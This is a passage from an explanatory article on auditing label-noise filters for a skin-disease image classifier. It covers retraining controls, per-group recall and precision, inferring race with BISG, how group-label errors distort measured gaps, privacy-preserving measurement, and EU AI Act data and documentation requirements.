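Random removal controls for dataset size by removing as many pictures from each class as the filter does, so any difference in results must come from which pictures are removed. Random removal deletes about 20 correctly labeled pictures of mycosis fungoides, two more than the filter, and leaves more mislabeled pictures in the data. Recall is still 3 points higher than with the filter, which suggests that the filter removed especially useful pictures. Feldman and Zhang used a similar control when they removed memorized images.

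Annotators have to check all 94 removed pictures to create the restored version. With a larger dataset, the auditor could restore only the correct examples of rare classes. That would also show whether the model does worse on a rare class because the filter removed that class's examples or because it removed examples of other classes. Filters that work during training, such as Co-teaching, produce no fixed list of deletions, so the auditor would have to make the network keep the confirmed examples.

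All four models need the same number of training steps. Otherwise, a model with less data might do worse because it trained for less time.

Results also vary with the random starting weights and the order of the examples, so the auditor should repeat each version with several random seeds. If recall for mycosis fungoides has a standard deviation of 6 points between runs, the difference between two averages of five runs has a standard error of 3.8 points, so a loss of 8 points is only about two standard errors. With 20 runs of each version, the standard error falls to 1.9 points. The random removals should differ from run to run, because one draw could happen to delete the best pictures.

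More runs don't reduce the uncertainty from a small test set. With 50 test pictures of mycosis fungoides, a recall of 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points. Comparisons between models tested on the same pictures are more precise than this margin suggests, because the mix of easy and difficult cases is the same for every model.

### Recall, precision and the worst group

Overall accuracy can rise while a model gets worse at detecting a rare class. In the example above, filtering raises overall accuracy from 87% to 90% on a test set with 600 pictures of eczema and 50 of mycosis fungoides. It also raises precision for mycosis fungoides, the share of the model's diagnoses of the disease that are right, from 29% to 37%. The model makes fewer false diagnoses of the disease, but it misses more real cases.

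Precision also depends on how common the disease is in the test set. With 50 pictures of each disease, the precision of the unfiltered model would be 83% instead of 29%. An auditor who enlarges the rare class to measure recall better should therefore reweight the results to match how common each disease is among the patients the model will be used on.

The auditor should calculate recall and precision for each class and group, as well as *worst-group accuracy*, the lowest accuracy of any group. With many groups and few test examples in each, this measured figure tends to be too low. If a model has a true accuracy of 80% on each of ten groups, and the test set has 20 pictures per group, the lowest measured accuracy will average about 66%. The worst group may also change from one run to the next, so the auditor should also track each group's average accuracy across runs.

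### Why the test set has to stay unfiltered

If the company applies the same filter to its test set, the harm can disappear from the results. Suppose the filter deletes 20 of the 50 test pictures of mycosis fungoides. The model trained on all the data recognized 25 of the 50, including 5 of the deleted ones, and the model trained on filtered data recognized 21, including 1 of the deleted ones. Both models recognized 20 of the remaining 30, so both have a recall of 67% and filtering seems harmless. If the company compares the second model's 67% on the filtered test set with the first model's 50% on the original one, filtering appears to have raised recall by 17 points.

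The company should therefore set the test data aside before running the filter, keep each patient's pictures on one side of the split, and have annotators relabel every test picture. They should correct wrong labels rather than delete the pictures. If they reviewed only the test pictures that the filter flags, they would miss the errors it can't detect, and a model that learned the same errors from the training data would be scored as correct for repeating them. The company should do the same with the data it uses to choose cut-offs and decide when to stop training.

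### Self-reported and inferred groups

Comparing groups requires knowing who belongs to them. The most direct way to find out is to ask, but few people may answer. Osoba, He and colleagues (2026) report in *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* that LinkedIn has self-reported race or ethnicity for only about 6% of its US members. Those who answered a voluntary survey may also differ from those who didn't. The researchers tried to correct for this statistically, and the corrected estimates showed the right direction of bias, but its size was hard to estimate accurately.

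Another approach is to infer the group. Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), a widely used method in the United States, estimates race or ethnicity from a person's surname and address using census tables:

P(race | surname, place) is proportional to P(race | surname) × P(place | race)

Suppose 60% of people with a certain surname are White and 40% are Black, and a Black American is four times as likely as a White American to live in this person's postal area. The odds that the person is Black are then 0.4 × 4 to 0.6 × 1, which is a probability of about 73%. The formula assumes that surname and place are unrelated among people of the same race, which Osoba and colleagues consider unlikely.

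BISG makes many mistakes when it has to assign each person to one category. In *STRATA*, Chalavadi, Leitch and Pastor (2025) tested it on voters in Florida, Georgia and North Carolina who had reported their own race. BISG labeled 28.0% of the non-White voters as White, compared with 17.8% for the researchers' own method. The researchers, who work for the company aequumAI, gave a figure of 41.8% for BISG in an earlier version of the paper but withdrew it because it came from a different experiment. They also cite evidence that BISG often labels minority residents of affluent neighborhoods as White.

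### How wrong group labels distort a gap

Wrong group labels mix the groups together, which usually makes the gap between them look smaller. If mistakes in the group labels are unrelated to the model's own errors within each group, then

measured gap = true gap × (a + b − 1)

where a is the share of people labeled as group A who belong to it, and b is the same share for group B. Suppose a model is wrong about 10% of 800 people in group A and 30% of 200 people in group B. If 28% of group B are labeled A and 5% of group A are labeled B, then a is 93% and b is 78%. The measured gap is 14 points instead of 20. Chalavadi and colleagues cite research on small-business lending in which BISG's errors reduced measured gaps in loan approval by up to 43%.

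The measured gap can also be larger than the true gap. Suppose the 56 members of group B labeled A live in affluent areas, and the model is wrong about only 10% of them. Its error rate on the other 144 must then be about 38%. The measured gap is almost 22 points, slightly more than the true gap.

In *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020) prove a limit on how misleading such measurements can be. Suppose a model's rate of positive predictions for a group appears no higher than the overall rate. If a share γ of the group's true members have the wrong group label, and the labels still give the group its correct size, its true rate can exceed the overall rate by at most γ. With 28% of members mislabeled, a gap of up to 28 percentage points could go undetected.

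A small sample that records both true and inferred groups can narrow the range. Suppose such a sample shows that 80 of every 100 people labeled B belong to group B, and the model makes errors on 25 of the 100. At most 20 of those errors can be on people from other groups, so the model makes errors on between 5 and 25 of the 80 true members, or 6% to 31%. Wang and colleagues build on this kind of audit by training models to meet a fairness requirement under every assignment of people to groups that is consistent with the data.

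### Averaging over probabilities without revealing them

LinkedIn avoids assigning anyone to a single race. It uses probabilities from BISG, combined with the self-reports, and calculates each group's result as a weighted average:

result for group j = Σ pᵢⱼ vᵢ / Σ pᵢⱼ

Here pᵢⱼ is the probability that person i belongs to group j, and vᵢ is the outcome, such as 1 if the model made an error and 0 if it didn't. A person with a 73% probability of being Black counts as 0.73 of a person in the average for Black members. In an audit of a filter, vᵢ could be 1 if the filter removed the person's data.

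Weighted averages can understate a gap in error rates even if the probabilities are accurate. Suppose 100 people are each 80% likely to belong to group B and 20% likely to belong to group A, and another 100 have the reverse probabilities. If the model is wrong about 30% of group B and 10% of group A, it makes 26 errors on the first 100 people and 14 on the second. The weighted averages are 23.6% for group B and 16.4% for group A, a gap of about 7 points instead of 20. Assigning everyone to their more probable group would give a gap of 12 points.

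The weighted average would be right if errors did not depend on race among people with the same surname and address. If errors depend only on race, the auditor can instead find the two error rates by solving 0.8B + 0.2A = 26% and 0.2B + 0.8A = 14%. A sample of people who report their own race can help show which assumption is closer to the truth.

The calculation also has to protect people's privacy. LinkedIn's system first randomly changes some self-reports. With six categories, it keeps each true answer with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 5), where a smaller ε gives more privacy. At ε = 2, it would keep about 60% of the answers. One team holds the race probabilities and another holds the model's results, and they match records using encrypted identifiers. The first team multiplies and adds the second team's results while they are encrypted, and the second team decrypts only the totals. LinkedIn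 deletes the individual data afterward.

Osoba and colleagues report that LinkedIn has used the system on two of its ranking models, so such measurements are feasible on a large scale. The system is less suited to small groups, partly because LinkedIn requires a minimum group size. It also reports a disparity only if the groups' confidence intervals don't overlap, which is a strict test. For example, error rates of 10% and 13.5%, each with a margin of error of 2 points, have overlapping intervals, even though the difference of 3.5 points is larger than its own margin of 2.8 points. Because the system never assigns individuals to groups, an auditor can't use it to pick out one group's removed examples for relabeling.

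### Clusters instead of groups

An auditor with no group data can divide the test set into clusters of examples with similar embeddings and measure recall in each. This may reveal a kind of picture the model fails on, and someone can then look at those pictures to see what they have in common. But the clusters may reflect lighting or the type of camera rather than skin color. Suppose two clusters each contain 80 pictures of light skin and 20 of dark skin, and the model is wrong about 10% of the light-skin pictures and 40% of the dark-skin ones. The error rate is 16% in both clusters, so comparing them doesn't reveal the gap. Similar results across clusters are therefore weak evidence that a model treats groups of people equally.

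### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for the data behind "high-risk" systems, such as software that helps decide on promotions at work. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, requires training, validation and test data to be "sufficiently representative" and, to the best extent possible, "free of errors and complete". A noise filter can remove errors but make a dataset less representative, and the article sets no numerical limit for either standard. The article explicitly covers labeling and cleaning. It also requires developers to examine their data for biases that are likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and to take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce them.

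These duties don't apply yet. The European Union postponed them from August 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which has been in force since July 27, 2026. They will apply from December 2, 2027, to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from August 2, 2028, to AI in products that need outside safety assessment under certain EU laws, including many medical devices. The later date would probably apply to a skin disease classifier.

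The Omnibus also changed the rules on using sensitive data to look for bias. EU law gives special protection to sensitive data, including data about health, religion, sexual orientation, and racial or ethnic origin. Sex and age are not on the list, although ordinary data protection law covers them. A new Article 4a allows developers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data when "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. Organizations that use high-risk systems, and developers and users of other AI, have the same permission if the possible bias is likely to cause the kinds of harm described above, but Article 4a doesn't oblige them to look for bias. The European Commission had proposed the looser standard of "necessary", but lawmakers restored the stricter one, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Article 4a is in a part of the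 Act that already applies, so developers can use it before the high-risk duties begin.

Its conditions affect how a company can audit a filter. The company must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not work. A test in which clusters missed a known gap could help show this. The company must also protect the sensitive data with measures such as replacing names with codes, limit who can see it, and record why it was needed. No other party may have access, which could make it hard to give outside auditors or annotators a list of people's ethnic origins. The company must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or when the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

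The AI Act bans systems that use biometric data, such as facial images, to infer an individual's race. But the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) exempts the labeling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets. Estimating race from photographs to label a test set for an audit seems to fit this exemption, although the conditions on sensitive data would still apply.

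### What a filter's documentation should record

The Act will require technical documentation for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists, among other items, labeling procedures, data cleaning methods, signed test reports, measures of potentially discriminatory effects, and accuracy for specific groups. Smaller companies may provide the documentation in a simplified form. Annex IV names outlier detection as an example of a cleaning method but doesn't explicitly require a count of the examples removed from each class or group. *TechOps* (2025), a set of documentation templates for the Act, notes that structured documentation also supports audits.

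Spain's AI supervisory agency offers a more specific model in AESIA's *Data and data governance guideline* (2025), which is not legally binding and predates the Omnibus. When a company deletes part of a dataset, for instance because someone has asked it to erase their data, the guide recommends assessing the effect on the remaining data and writing a report. It discusses the case of one former employee, whose deletion has no material effect. A filter that deletes thousands of examples has a stronger claim to such a report, which should include:

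- the filter's version, score, cut-off and action, the model and data it used for scoring, and the number of filtering rounds
- the number of examples before and after filtering for each class, group and combination of the two
- the false removal rates and missed errors, with sample sizes, margins of error and the annotators' qualifications
- the results of all four versions of the retraining test, with the number of runs and the variation between them
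- the origin of the test set, who relabeled it, and confirmation that nobody filtered it
- the source of the group labels, the share of people they cover and their known error rates
- the limit on unequal removal that the company set in advance, and what it did if the filter exceeded the limit

The company should calculate the group figures before it has to delete the sensitive data. Afterward, it can keep a table showing, for example, that the filter removed 12% of one group and 5% of another, as long as the counts are too large to identify anyone. If a class has only five pictures of patients with dark skin, even the count could reveal something about an individual, so the company may have to restrict access to that part of the report.
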